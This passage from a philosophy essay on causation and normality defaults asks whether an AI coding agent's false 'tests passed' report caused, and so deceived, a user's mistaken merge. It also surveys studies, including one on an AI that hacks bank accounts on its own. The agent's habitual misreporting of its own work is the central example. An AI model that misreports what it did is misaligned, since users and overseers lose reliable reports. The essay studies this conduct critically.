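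This result fits the view of Sytsma and colleagues that causal statements about agents express judgments of responsibility. Like the habitual jaywalker, someone who keeps taking pens makes a bad outcome more likely. In the original story, the problem arises some hours after the two men take their pens. Sytsma and colleagues removed this delay in study 5, and the effect remained. This counts against the simpler explanation that a man who takes a pen almost every time he passes the desk may have taken several by the time the problem arose.

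These studies suggest that if people judge the coding agent as they judged John, they would rate its false report as more of a cause when misreporting is its habit. Under a statistical default, a habitual false report is not a cause. It would also be no defense that other companies' models misreport just as often.

But people may not judge an AI agent as they judge a person. In Morris and colleagues' lottery, people rated a draw as more of a cause the rarer it was. A box of balls has no character or foresight, so a rare draw is only a surprise. If people see the coding agent as a machine, they may regard a rare false report as a malfunction and rate it as more of a cause than a habitual one. The responsibility view also applies most clearly to someone who could have known what the habit would lead to. For a language model, that may be the developer, who can see the rate across many users,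 so the habit might raise the developer's rating more than the agent's.

The evidence about habits is fairly narrow despite the 1,675 participants, because all six studies used the pen story and all the participants were native English speakers who volunteered online. The studies provide good evidence against a theory meant to cover every case, but weaker evidence about particular cases unlike the pen story.

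### What people call normal

Halpern and Hitchcock's single ordering assumes that people's sense of what is normal combines frequency with rules. Bear and Knobe tested this assumption in *Normality*. They divided 92 people into three groups and asked about 20 everyday quantities. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the third said what amount was normal. The table shows four of the mean answers.

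| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a person watches in a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies a person tells in a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Amount of money a person cheats on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount was between the average and the ideal. Both predicted the normal amount, but the average had about twice the weight. The average alone explained 93% of the variation between quantities, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%.

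How far the ideal shifts what people consider normal matters for setting a default, and it varied a lot. People put the normal number of lies at about a third of the average, the normal rate of cheating on exams at a little under half, and the normal amount of tax cheating slightly above average. As a rough illustration, if people adjusted a coding agent's 80% rate of false reports in the same proportions, they would consider a rate of 28% normal if they treated false reports like lies, 37% if like exam cheating, and 84% if like tax cheating. A false report would be abnormal in the first two cases and normal in the third.

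Bear and Knobe also found that people's sense of what is normal mixes the average with the ideal when they controlled what people knew. They showed 302 people 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, each for one second, with a grade from A to F for how well it worked. Some people saw mostly short tools and others mostly long ones, and the computer chose the best length at random for each person. One group then adjusted a picture of the tool to a normal length, and their answers moved toward both the average and the best length. A control group adjusted the picture to the average length instead, and their answers followed the true average but moved slightly away from the best length. The grades therefore influenced what people thought was normal, and not because people misremembered the average. However, both influences were weak and together explained only 15% of the variation in answers.

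The effect of the ideal was weaker still when Bear and Knobe avoided the word "normal". They asked 101 people whether various amounts were large or small, and worked out the amount at which people switched from one to the other. This switching point depended almost entirely on the average, though the ideal still had a detectable effect. For television, it was 3.83 hours, much closer to the average of 4 hours than to the ideal of 2.34. The relative weight of the ideal and the average therefore seems to depend partly on how the question is worded.

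A group's mean answer can fall between the average and the ideal even if no individual mixes the two. Suppose half of a sample rates a common but forbidden report 6 out of 7 for normality because it is common, and the other half rates it 2 because it is forbidden. The mean is 4, although nobody thinks the report is moderately normal. In the tool study, 47% of individual answers fell between the average and the ideal length, compared with a third expected by chance. This suggests that some people mix the two, but more than half of the answers fell outside that range.

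Wysocki (2024), in *Normality*, addressed this problem with four experiments. The first two showed that judgments of normality depend on both how frequent and how good something is, but left open whether different people were using different standards. In the third, people judged contrasting scenarios one after another, and only frequency affected their judgments. In the fourth, people judged each scenario on its own, and both frequency and goodness influenced the same person's answers, though people who were more sensitive to one tended to be less sensitive to the other.

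The result for contrasting scenarios matters for how philosophers test their theories. Comparing six combinations of habit and rule side by side in a table may lead a philosopher to judge normality by frequency alone. A user who discovers one false report is more like the people who saw a single scenario, so she may give the rule more weight than the philosopher does.

### Rival explanations of the effect of rules

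Sytsma (2019), in *Structure and Norms*, reports that in a range of cases where two agents do the same thing and together produce an outcome, people rate the one who breaks a norm as more of a cause. Researchers agree on this finding but explain it differently.

Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering and Icard and colleagues' measure are both explanations based on alternatives. When Jane breaks the policy, people readily imagine her keeping it and notice that the system would not have crashed. On the responsibility view, "Jane caused the crash" means something close to "Jane is responsible for the crash", which would explain why rules matter. Others think the effect is a bias in which people exaggerate Jane's causal role because they want to blame her. A fourth possibility is that people's concept of causation doesn't involve norms, but they interpret "Did Jane cause the crash?" as a question about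 who is accountable for it.

Sytsma (2021), in *The Responsibility Account*, notes that the main explanations differ on the contexts in which the effect should appear, which kinds of judgment it should affect and which norms should produce it. We can test the explanations on each of these points.

In *Reversing the Norm Effect on Causal Attributions*, Schwenkler and Sytsma (2020) found that when the outcome is good, people rate the agent who followed the norm as more of a cause than the one who broke it. This counts against the view that people call rule-breakers causes because they readily imagine the rule being kept, since on that view it should not matter whether the outcome was good or bad. Suppose the merge that followed our agent's false report repaired a serious fault. People would probably be less willing to say that the agent caused the repair because it had misreported, which looks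 more like withholding credit than comparing alternatives. Schwenkler and Sytsma think the explanation lies in how people interpret statements of the form "X caused Y", which supports both the responsibility view and the idea that people misread the question.

The explanation based on alternatives has also lost some of its support. Icard and colleagues' best evidence against explaining causal judgments by blame was abnormal deflation, where people judge someone who breaks a rule to be less of a cause if either of two acts would have been enough. *The Effects of Single versus Joint Evaluations on Causal Attributions* (Sytsma, 2019) reports four studies that failed to reproduce it. Sytsma's participants rated both agents, while Icard and colleagues' participants rated only one, and Sytsma investigated whether this explains the different results. If it does, abnormal deflation may still be real,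 but it would depend on how many agents participants rate, which has nothing to do with the story.

Changing the wording of the question can test whether people are judging causation or accountability. Livengood and colleagues asked about Jane's action instead of Jane herself, to draw attention away from whom to blame, and the rating stayed high. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann, by contrast, found that the effect of norms disappears when the question is unambiguously causal. These findings are compatible, because people may still read "caused" in "Jane's action caused the crash" as asking about accountability. People also give similar answers about the pens when they rate who "is responsible for" the problem. We would expect this if "caused" means "is responsible for", but also if people misread an ambiguous question.

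It matters which norms affect causal judgments, because some rules are irrelevant to the outcome. In five preregistered experiments, 2,688 participants judged agents who broke rules that were silly or had nothing to do with what happened. Participants still rated the rule-breakers as more of a cause, and not because they thought those agents had wanted or foreseen the harm. This is evidence of bias, since breaking a silly rule should not make someone more responsible for an unrelated accident. If our agent's report also broke a rule against using bullet points, people might rate it as more of a cause of the merge, even though the user would have believed it in any format.

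None of the explanations easily accounts for all these results. The effects of habits and good outcomes count against explanations based on alternatives, and the results for silly rules count against the responsibility view. A bias from wanting to blame someone would not by itself explain why the effect disappears when the question is clearly causal. Perhaps people first read the question as being about accountability and then judge accountability with some bias.

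### Judgments about AI agents

The stories about pens and log-ins involve only people. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

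In the first of five studies, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides on its own to hack accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. In explaining their ratings, they most often mentioned intention or foresight (26% of responses), followed by the AI's autonomy (20%) and norm violation (18%).

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, the user's causal rating was 82 and the AI's was 62.2. When the user set only the goal, the ratings were 50.9 for the user and 79.5 for the AI. When the AI also chose the goal, because it wanted more influence in society, the ratings were 48 and 78.1. The ratings changed mainly when the AI chose its own means instead of following instructions, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

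The AI broke the law in all three versions, and when the user ordered the hacking, the user did wrong too. A rule-based ordering that treats both acts as forbidden does not explain why the user's rating was then 20 points higher. But-for dependence doesn't explain it either, because participants thought the losses were about as likely without the user as without the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people give less causal weight to an executor that seems unable to refuse. Our agent chose to misreport while doing a task the user had given it for an innocent purpose, so it is closer to the AI that chose its own means. An agent whose operator had told it to end every report with "All checks passed" is closer to the AI that followed orders.

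In the third study, the AI and the human swapped roles, with the AI giving the instruction and the human doing the hacking. The table combines these results with those of the second study. (Carro and Lagnado's text and table give slightly different means for the swapped roles, by about two points at most. These are from their table.)

| Instruction | Roles | Causal rating of the instructor | Causal rating of the hacker |
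|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | Human instructs AI | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Make money by hacking | AI instructs human | 56.3 | 84.4 |
| Make money | Human instructs AI | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| Make money | AI instructs human | 27.4 | 92.7 |

When the instruction specified hacking, participants rated the human higher, whether the human gave the instruction or did the hacking. When it specified only the goal, they rated the hacker higher, but a human hacker still scored 13 points more than an AI hacker. Participants therefore judged the same conduct to be less of a cause when an AI did it. Someone who bases verdicts on ordinary judgments would have to accept that a programmer who falsely said the tests had passed caused the merge more than a coding agent that wrote the same sentence.

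The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran security tests, and the user asked only for money and left the system unsupervised. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user who had ordered the hacking, and about as causal as the AI that had chosen to hack. The user's rating was lower than in the second study, particularly when she had asked only for money, but the AI's rating changed little. For the coding case, this suggests that blaming the developer for training the agent badly would not make people see the agent as less of a cause, but might lead them to excuse the user who never opened the log.

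In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado also lowered the user's rating by describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool at 78.4, the model at 68.7 and the user at 25. The user's rating was 50.9 when the AI was described as a single system. The researchers had not told participants to divide a fixed total among the causes. A coding agent also has two parts, a model and a harness, so an incident report that lists them separately might make the user seem less of a cause than one that calls them "the agent".

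These studies do not set frequency against rules, because the hacking is always illegal and participants don't learn how often the AI has done it before. To test the coding case, an experimenter could independently vary three facts: how often this agent misreports, how often other models do, and whether the agent's specification forbids it. If people judge the agent as they judged the men in the pen story, a habit of misreporting and a rule against it will both raise the causal rating of the agent's report, and how often other models misreport will make no difference. If people use a single sense of normality, the rule will raise the rating, and frequent misreporting by the agent or by other models will lower it. Wysocki's and Sytsma's results suggest that each participant should see only one version, and that the experimenter should compare ratings of the report alone with ratings of the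 report and the unopened log together.

### Using people's judgments to reach verdicts

Many theorists think a theory of actual causation is better the more closely its results for particular cases match the judgments of people without philosophical training. Livengood and colleagues call this the folk attribution desideratum, the "FAD" of their title. Anyone who accepts it has to treat these experiments as evidence for or against a theory. Livengood and colleagues conclude that Halpern and Hitchcock should drop typicality and base the ordering on rules about what people may and may not do. In the coding case, the default for R would then come from the specification or some other rule, not from the agent's record.

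Someone judging whether an AI deceived its user has less reason to accept the desideratum. On the definition used here, an agent deceives its user only if it causes her decision, and we decide whether the agent did wrong partly by asking whether it deceived her. If "caused" in ordinary speech means something close to "is responsible for", then relying on people's ratings brings responsibility in too early. The broken rule would help to show that the agent caused the merge, and therefore that it deceived the user, and we would then count the deception as a second fault. The ratings of rule-breakers would accurately reflect what people mean by "caused", but they would measure something other than the causation the definition requires.

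The explanation of the effect therefore matters more than its size. If a wish to blame distorts people's causal judgments, an evaluator should try to correct for the distortion, even if nearly everyone shares it. If the ratings express judgments of responsibility, the evaluator can use them as evidence about responsibility and settle causation separately, for instance by asking what would have happened if the agent had admitted that it never ran the tests. If people think about causes by comparing what happened with normal alternatives, the ratings still don't show that an evaluator should do the same. People might reason this way because it is quick, or because it works well for judging neighbors and colleagues, whose habits they know.

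Ratings are more directly useful for predicting how others will react to a verdict. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a company that defends itself by showing that its agent always misreports should expect an unsympathetic jury. Experiments can also expose influences that nobody would defend as reasons for a verdict, such as whether a questionnaire mentions the computer system or whether an incident report describes the AI as one system or two. An evaluator has reason to distrust a verdict that changes with such details, whichever norm sets the default.

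## Which norm should set the default

An evaluator can learn from ratings how people use the word "cause", but not whether she should use it the same way. That depends partly on what a causal verdict is for. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, point out that structural equations already let us predict what will happen, work out the results of interfering, and say how things could have gone differently. Someone who has the equation B = R × (1 − C) can do all this for the mistaken merge, so it isn't obvious what she learns by adding that the report caused it.

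### What causal judgments are for

Hitchcock and Knobe answer that the equations identify everything we could change to alter an outcome, while judgments of actual causation pick out what we should change. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second is worth her attention. They think the concept of actual causation is worth having because the criteria people ordinarily use tend to lead them to good targets for intervention. They don't claim that "cause" means "the best thing to change".

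They give a separate reason for each kind of norm. Statistical norms matter because we want a remedy that will work again. Suppose a reviewer rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times on a page. Either sending the paper to another reviewer or removing the extra "and"s would have saved it. But few reviewers have this quirk, so only sending the paper to another reviewer is a remedy that will help with other papers.

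Moral norms matter because some remedies cause other harms. In the pen story, the department could stop the professor from taking pens, or let him continue and make the assistant go without. Either would leave a pen for the receptionist, but the second inconveniences an innocent person to make up for someone else's fault.

Their example for norms of proper functioning is a factory where one worker is supposed to oil the machines and another is not. The first worker forgets, and a machine breaks down. Having the second worker oil the machines would also have prevented the breakdown, but she has her own job, and neither would know whether a machine still needed oil without asking the other or inspecting it. Enforcing the original assignment avoids these problems.

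To show that such judgments don't just express blame, Hitchcock and Knobe surveyed 3,422 people about cases where nobody is to blame. In one, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch the battery, though only one is supposed to. On a scale from 1 to 7, mean agreement that the misplaced wire caused the short circuit was 4.9, against 2.7 for the other wire. In another, a doctor approves a drug that hospital policy forbids, a pharmacist also signs, and the patient recovers. Mean agreement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery was 3.9, against 2.5 for the pharmacist's. The drug case is weaker evidence, because both means are below the neutral point and Schwenkler and Sytsma later found the opposite pattern for good outcomes.

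Each of the three reasons favors correcting an abnormality over adding a second one to cancel it. Hitchcock and Knobe don't say which reason should take priority when an event is normal by one norm and abnormal by another. They think people form a single overall judgment of normality and use rules as a substitute when they don't know the frequencies. In the coding case we may know the frequencies, and they can conflict with the rule.

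Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, describes a different purpose for causal claims. She proposes that a claim is valuable if it identifies an "exportable" dependence, meaning one stable enough to use for prediction and intervention in other situations. For example, if Romeo intends to reach Juliet, he will get to her even if a wall is in the way, but if he trips and falls into her, a slightly different stumble would have missed her. Lombrozo's experiments fit this idea. When an event only removed an obstacle to an outcome, and so had no physical connection with it, people were more willing to call the event a cause if someone had intended the outcome.

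Halpern and Hitchcock cite Lombrozo in support of defaults, but her idea gives less support to a default based on the agent's habit than it may seem to. The merge depends on the report whenever the log is closed, which is 90% of the time if users open it 10% of the time. The merge depends on the closed log only when the agent misreports. The invented company's agent misreports in 80% of the cases where the tests would not run, but in 8% of all its reports. The dependence on the report therefore holds more often, and is more exportable, in both classes of cases, even though the agent habitually misreports in the first.

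### Repair, responsibility, reliance and monitoring

Neither Hitchcock and Knobe nor Lombrozo discusses AI agents, so the following is an inference from their arguments. Four people might look into the mistaken merge, each for a different reason.

The developer wants to repair the model, so she needs a prescriptive default to identify the fault. The story of the reviewer shows why frequency is a poor guide for her. If most reviewers disliked the word "and", a sensible author would stop using it, but a journal editor would try to change the reviewers. Similarly, users of an agent that usually misreports should read the logs, but the developer can change the agent. A default based on how the agent usually behaves would lead her to look at the users' behavior instead of the fault she is best placed to fix. Once she has identified the fault, frequencies help her locate it, since all 160 false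 reports came from the 200 cases where the tests would not run.

Even so, the best repair may not involve the event we would call the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe mention a proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi that the cause of a harm is whoever could have avoided it at the least cost. If the software around the model could attach the test output to every report, that might be much cheaper than retraining. Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish their view from Calabresi's and accept that the ordinary criteria for identifying a cause won't always lead to the best intervention. A developer should therefore compare the possible repairs directly. The rule defines what counts as a repair, and she doesn't need a causal verdict to choose among them.

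An auditor assigning responsibility also needs a rule for what each party should have done. She should apply it only when judging fault, as Du and Chen do, to avoid counting one breach twice.

A user deciding whether to rely on the agent needs to know how often its reports are false. Hitchcock and Knobe themselves say that nobody needs the concept of actual causation for prediction or rational deliberation. Suppose that 8% of the agent's reports that tests passed are false, that merging on a false report wastes an hour of the user's time, and that reading the log takes four minutes. Skipping the log would lose her 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, so she should read it. If reading it took six minutes, she should not. The specification matters to her only as evidence of how often the reports are false.

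A monitor watching many agents for signs of trouble looks for departures from the usual pattern. A rise in false reports from 8% to 15% would be a good reason to investigate, and a rule against all false reports would not reveal the increase. But the monitor can't tell from frequency which departures are bad. In the 200 cases where the tests would not run, the 40 honest reports are the unusual ones, so a search for outliers would flag the agent's admissions. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, notes a similar complication for theories of causation, that wrong acts and acts that go beyond duty both depart from the norm, but in importantly different ways.

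So the person who most needs to know a frequency doesn't need a causal judgment, and the two people who most need a rule can apply it without making it part of how they judge causes.

### Doing without defaults

Mill and Lewis held the older view that causation itself involves no selection. Hall likewise says that a complete list of the causes of a forest fire, in the "egalitarian" sense of "cause", includes the oxygen and the dry wood. Hitchcock and Knobe agree that the equations involve no selection. But they argue that if actual causation were egalitarian too, it would add nothing to the equations and we might as well stop talking about it.

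*Cause without Default* (Blanchard and Schaffer 2017) defends causal models without defaults. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, sorts their case into three objections to defaults. Defaults are unnecessary, because the examples that seem to require them come from badly chosen models. They are unclear, because "normal" covers several standards that may conflict. And they are psychologically implausible, because the influence of norms on people's causal judgments is better explained as a bias. Blanchard and Schaffer describe defaults as close to a free parameter that "gives the theorist leeway to hand-write the result she wants". The six combinations of habit and rule support this complaint, since the same equation and facts gave several different verdicts.

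Blanchard and Schaffer propose instead allowing variables only the values we are willing to take seriously. If some flowers die that either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved by watering them, we blame only the gardener. Blanchard and Schaffer's explanation is that nobody can seriously imagine the queen watering the flowers, so a good model has no variable for her and needs no default.

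In the coding case, this approach removes the colleagues who had no reason to look at the log. It keeps the report as a variable as long as an honest report is a serious possibility, which it surely is if the agent admitted the truth in 20% of similar cases. This requirement is much easier to meet than the normality condition, but if an agent misreported 999 times in 1,000, its developer could still say that an honest report was not a serious possibility and leave R out of the model.

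Fischer replies that this approach moves the problem somewhere worse. Someone who oddly believes that the queen is in charge of the watering will build a model that contains only the queen, so a contestable view about duties now affects the model as well as the verdict. Fischer concedes that Blanchard and Schaffer are right about the examples that first motivated defaults. He also doubts Halpern and Hitchcock's account of philosophers who deny that omissions are causes, because those philosophers would hardly agree that absences are always more normal than events. A living person, for example, usually breathes. He defends defaults because they help people who disagree find out what they disagree about.

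Defaults let people who disagree about norms share a causal model. Suppose the developer thinks the user should have read the log and takes the false report for granted, while the user thinks the agent should have told the truth and takes it for granted that nobody reads logs. If each leaves out what they take for granted, the developer's equation is B = 1 − C and the user's is B = R, and neither model can express the other's claim. With defaults, both can use B = R × (1 − C) and see that they disagree about what to expect of the agent and the user.

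Other disputes are about the equations, and defaults should not obscure them. Fischer discusses a report by Frontex, the European border agency, which said that rescue missions near Libya encouraged more dangerous crossings while deaths rose between 2015 and 2016. He thinks the report's critics mainly reject the agency's assumptions about how the missions, crossings and deaths were connected. Likewise, a developer who says that the user would have merged the code whatever she believed makes a claim about the equation for merging. Researchers could test that claim by showing similar users an honest report.

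An assessor who drops defaults must still choose which possibilities to consider. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. Alice, a pigeon, pecks only at scarlet things and lives beside a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. The claim "if the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true if we hold the factory's output fixed, because any red chip there would be scarlet. It is false if the chip could have been any color. In the coding case, R has two values, a false claim and an admission, which cover every alternative only if we hold fixed that the agent says something about the tests. If the report could be silent about them, two values are not enough.

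Halpern and Hitchcock answer the charge of subjectivity by placing the objectivity in the equations. They call actual causation "the wrong place to look for objectivity" because people use it to attribute responsibility after the event. They think people expect more objectivity from it because English uses the same verb for a neuron making another fire and an assassin bringing about a death. Fischer finds this division too neat because norms already influence the choice of variables, and judgments of actual causation need some objective core to identify good targets for intervention.

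Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, goes further, arguing that normality orderings create unclarity, face counterexamples, and predict conflicting intuitions where our judgments are firm. He thinks structural equations can represent causal structure but cannot be turned into a complete theory of what caused what, with or without an ordering. The habitual false report may be a case where the ordering predicts conflict but judgment is firm. Weighing habit against rule makes the relevant worlds incomparable, but few people misled by the agent would feel torn about whether its message had misled them.

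An assessor who dropped normality would give the equation and say that the user would not have merged under the false belief if either the agent had admitted the truth or the user had opened the log. She would call both the agent's misreport and the user's not opening the log causes, without ranking them. If her model included colleagues who could have spoken up, she would list their silence too. She could separately record how often the agent misreports and which rules it broke. The list of causes might be long, and it would not by itself show what to fix.

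For a verdict of deception, the length of the list of causes matters less than Hitchcock and Knobe's argument suggests. They explain why we single out *the* cause of an outcome, but the definition of deception requires only that the agent's decision be *a* cause of the user's. It also requires intention and belief, and those two conditions exclude many of the causes on the list. Suppose one colleague never looked at the log, while another read it and kept quiet so that the merge would go ahead. Without defaults, the silence of each is a cause. But only the second intended the merge and knew that the tests had not run, so only the second deceived the user by keeping quiet. That seems the right result, and we can reach it without ranking worlds.

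This approach still needs a norm, because the test of intention requires a reference policy. But the assessor has to defend one choice of comparison instead of two, and she can't clear an agent by choosing a different norm for each.

### Objective facts that someone can change

Halpern and Hitchcock grant that statistical norms are arguably objective while other norms don't seem to be. This is a weaker reason to prefer frequencies for judging AI agents than it looks, because an interested party can bring about an objective fact. Whoever trains a model can change how often it behaves in a certain way, much as whoever writes a specification can revise its rules.

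A frequency-based default also gives the developer a bad incentive, even if she has no wish to manipulate anything. The agent in the invented company made false reports in 160 of the 200 cases where the tests would not run. Because misreporting was usual there, none of those reports counts as a cause under the normality condition. Suppose the developer retrains the model and cuts the rate to 49%, or 98 false reports. Honest reports are now more common, so every false report that led to a mistaken merge counts as a cause. If the company counted its agent's deceptions this way, its total would rise from zero to as many as 98 because the agent had become more honest. If a rule set the default instead, the number of false reports that could count would fall from 160 to 98.

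A measure without a cutoff, such as that of Icard and colleagues, avoids the sudden jump. Counting over a population that the developer doesn't control, such as human programmers or other companies' models, also avoids it, because a single developer can't easily shift such a rate. But different companies' models may change in the same direction if similar training methods reward similar reports, and a rate for other companies' agents is little help in predicting what this agent was likely to do.

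### Where definitions of harm put the default

Defining harm involves the same choice. If you consider giving a friend a present and decide not to, she is worse off than she would have been, but you haven't harmed her. A definition of harm that only compares what happened with what would have happened can't explain why not.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare a person's actual situation with a default utility, a baseline level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for her than the default, when another action would have led to a better one. If you don't give your friend a present, she is still at her default, so you haven't harmed her.

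They don't apply the definition to false test reports, but we can. Let the user's utility be 1 if she knows that the tests never ran and 0 if she merges in the false belief that they passed. An honest report would have given the misled user 1 instead of 0. Whether the false report harmed her depends on the default.

| Source of the default utility | Default | Was she harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| The report she was entitled to under a rule of honesty | 1 | Yes |
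| The most common result for users in her position | 0 | No |
| The average result for users in her position | 0.28 | Yes |

The last two rows assume that the agent misreports 80% of the time and that users independently open the log 10% of the time, so 72% of users are misled. Both rows use statistical norms but give different results. The choice between the most common value and the average hardly matters for R but matters a great deal for well-being. With the average as the default, any misled user counts as harmed unless every user is misled.

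Beckers, Chockler and Halpern put the norm in a different place, though they don't say which row to choose. On their account, the report caused the merge in all three rows, and the norm affects only whether the result was bad enough to count as harm. *Counterfactual harm* puts the norm in the action used for comparison. If misreporting were the default action there, a misreport could never count as harm. George and colleagues' measure has the same difficulty with an agent that makes the expected move.

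When the question is about harm, the default could also be how the user would have fared without the agent, a baseline that the developer neither trains nor writes. If she would have run the tests herself, her default is 1 and the false report harmed her. If she would have merged the code knowing it was untested, she would still have had no false belief, so her default is again 1.

### Weighing the options

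Livengood and colleagues would put rules first, and Beckers and Vennekens do so wherever a norm exists. For an AI agent, the natural source of those rules is the specification. Using it gives the developer the right incentive when she improves the model, and a critic can look the rule up. The weaknesses are that the developer wrote the rule and that an operator's instruction may require the false report.

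Statistical norms could set the default. Halpern's early proposal, which ranked worlds by likelihood, comes closest to this view, and Hitchcock and Knobe's argument that a remedy should work in future cases also supports it. This default suits the user and the monitor, who want to know what to expect. But they don't need a verdict about one past merge, and if the agent habitually misreported, this default would keep its report from counting as a cause of that merge.

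One option is to set the default by a single overall sense of normality that combines habits and rules. Hitchcock and Knobe think people judge this way, and Icard and colleagues build it into their measure. It works when habits and rules agree. When they conflict, the result depends on how much weight each gets, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether habits or rules produced it.

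Du and Chen's advice to state the standard behind a verdict suggests reporting both verdicts, and so does Fischer's case for defaults. For our merge, the entry might read, "A cause under the specification in force that day, which forbids such claims; not a cause by frequency, since the agent misreported in 160 of 200 similar cases." A reader can check each part and ask for a different reference class. But someone who must decide whether the agent deceived the user still has to choose between the verdicts, and a developer may quote only the one that suits her.

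*Using an outside norm.* Halpern and Hitchcock suggest an outside norm for philosophers who want no moral or social norms in causation. The default is the state of the system at some starting time, and any change from it is atypical. Gallow similarly treats not firing as the state a neuron stays in unless something acts on it. He adds that a theory with defaults is incomplete without an independent account of which values are the defaults. If the starting time is when the user gives our agent its task, the agent has not yet written a report and nobody has opened the log. The agent's false claim is then a change from the default, but the user's leaving the log unopened is not. Of the two, only the claim is a cause, however often the agent misreports.

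This gives the expected verdict, but for a reason that has little to do with honesty. If the agent had said nothing about the skipped tests and the user had taken its silence to mean that they had passed, the silence would not have changed the starting state and so would not count as a cause of her mistake. In Smyth and colleagues' study, agents often failed to mention files they had not opened, and the same reasoning would excuse many of them. It would also excuse a user who neglected a duty to read the log.

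An outside norm based on function handles these cases better. People use test reports to learn whether code works without running the tests themselves, so a report should reflect the results. A report that leaves out a skipped run fails to do this, just as a false one does. Hitchcock and Knobe's factory example gives a reason to enforce such a norm whether or not a program can do wrong. When a team relies on reports to decide what to merge, unreliable reports force every reviewer to inspect every log, just as the second worker in the factory would have to check every machine for oil. Du and Chen's proposal to test against what a reasonable agent would have done is close to this norm in practice, provided that someone other than the developer writes the test.

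A norm based on function is less precise than a specification. The specification can settle what the function leaves open, such as how much detail a report should give. But the function should take priority if the specification or an operator's instruction permits or requires a false report. This gives a more sensible verdict than the rule-based ordering did in the case of the company that has its agent make planned false claims to test its programmers. The false claim departs from the purpose of a test report, so it is a cause of the programmer's merge. The fact that the agent was following instructions is relevant to whether the agent or the company is responsible.
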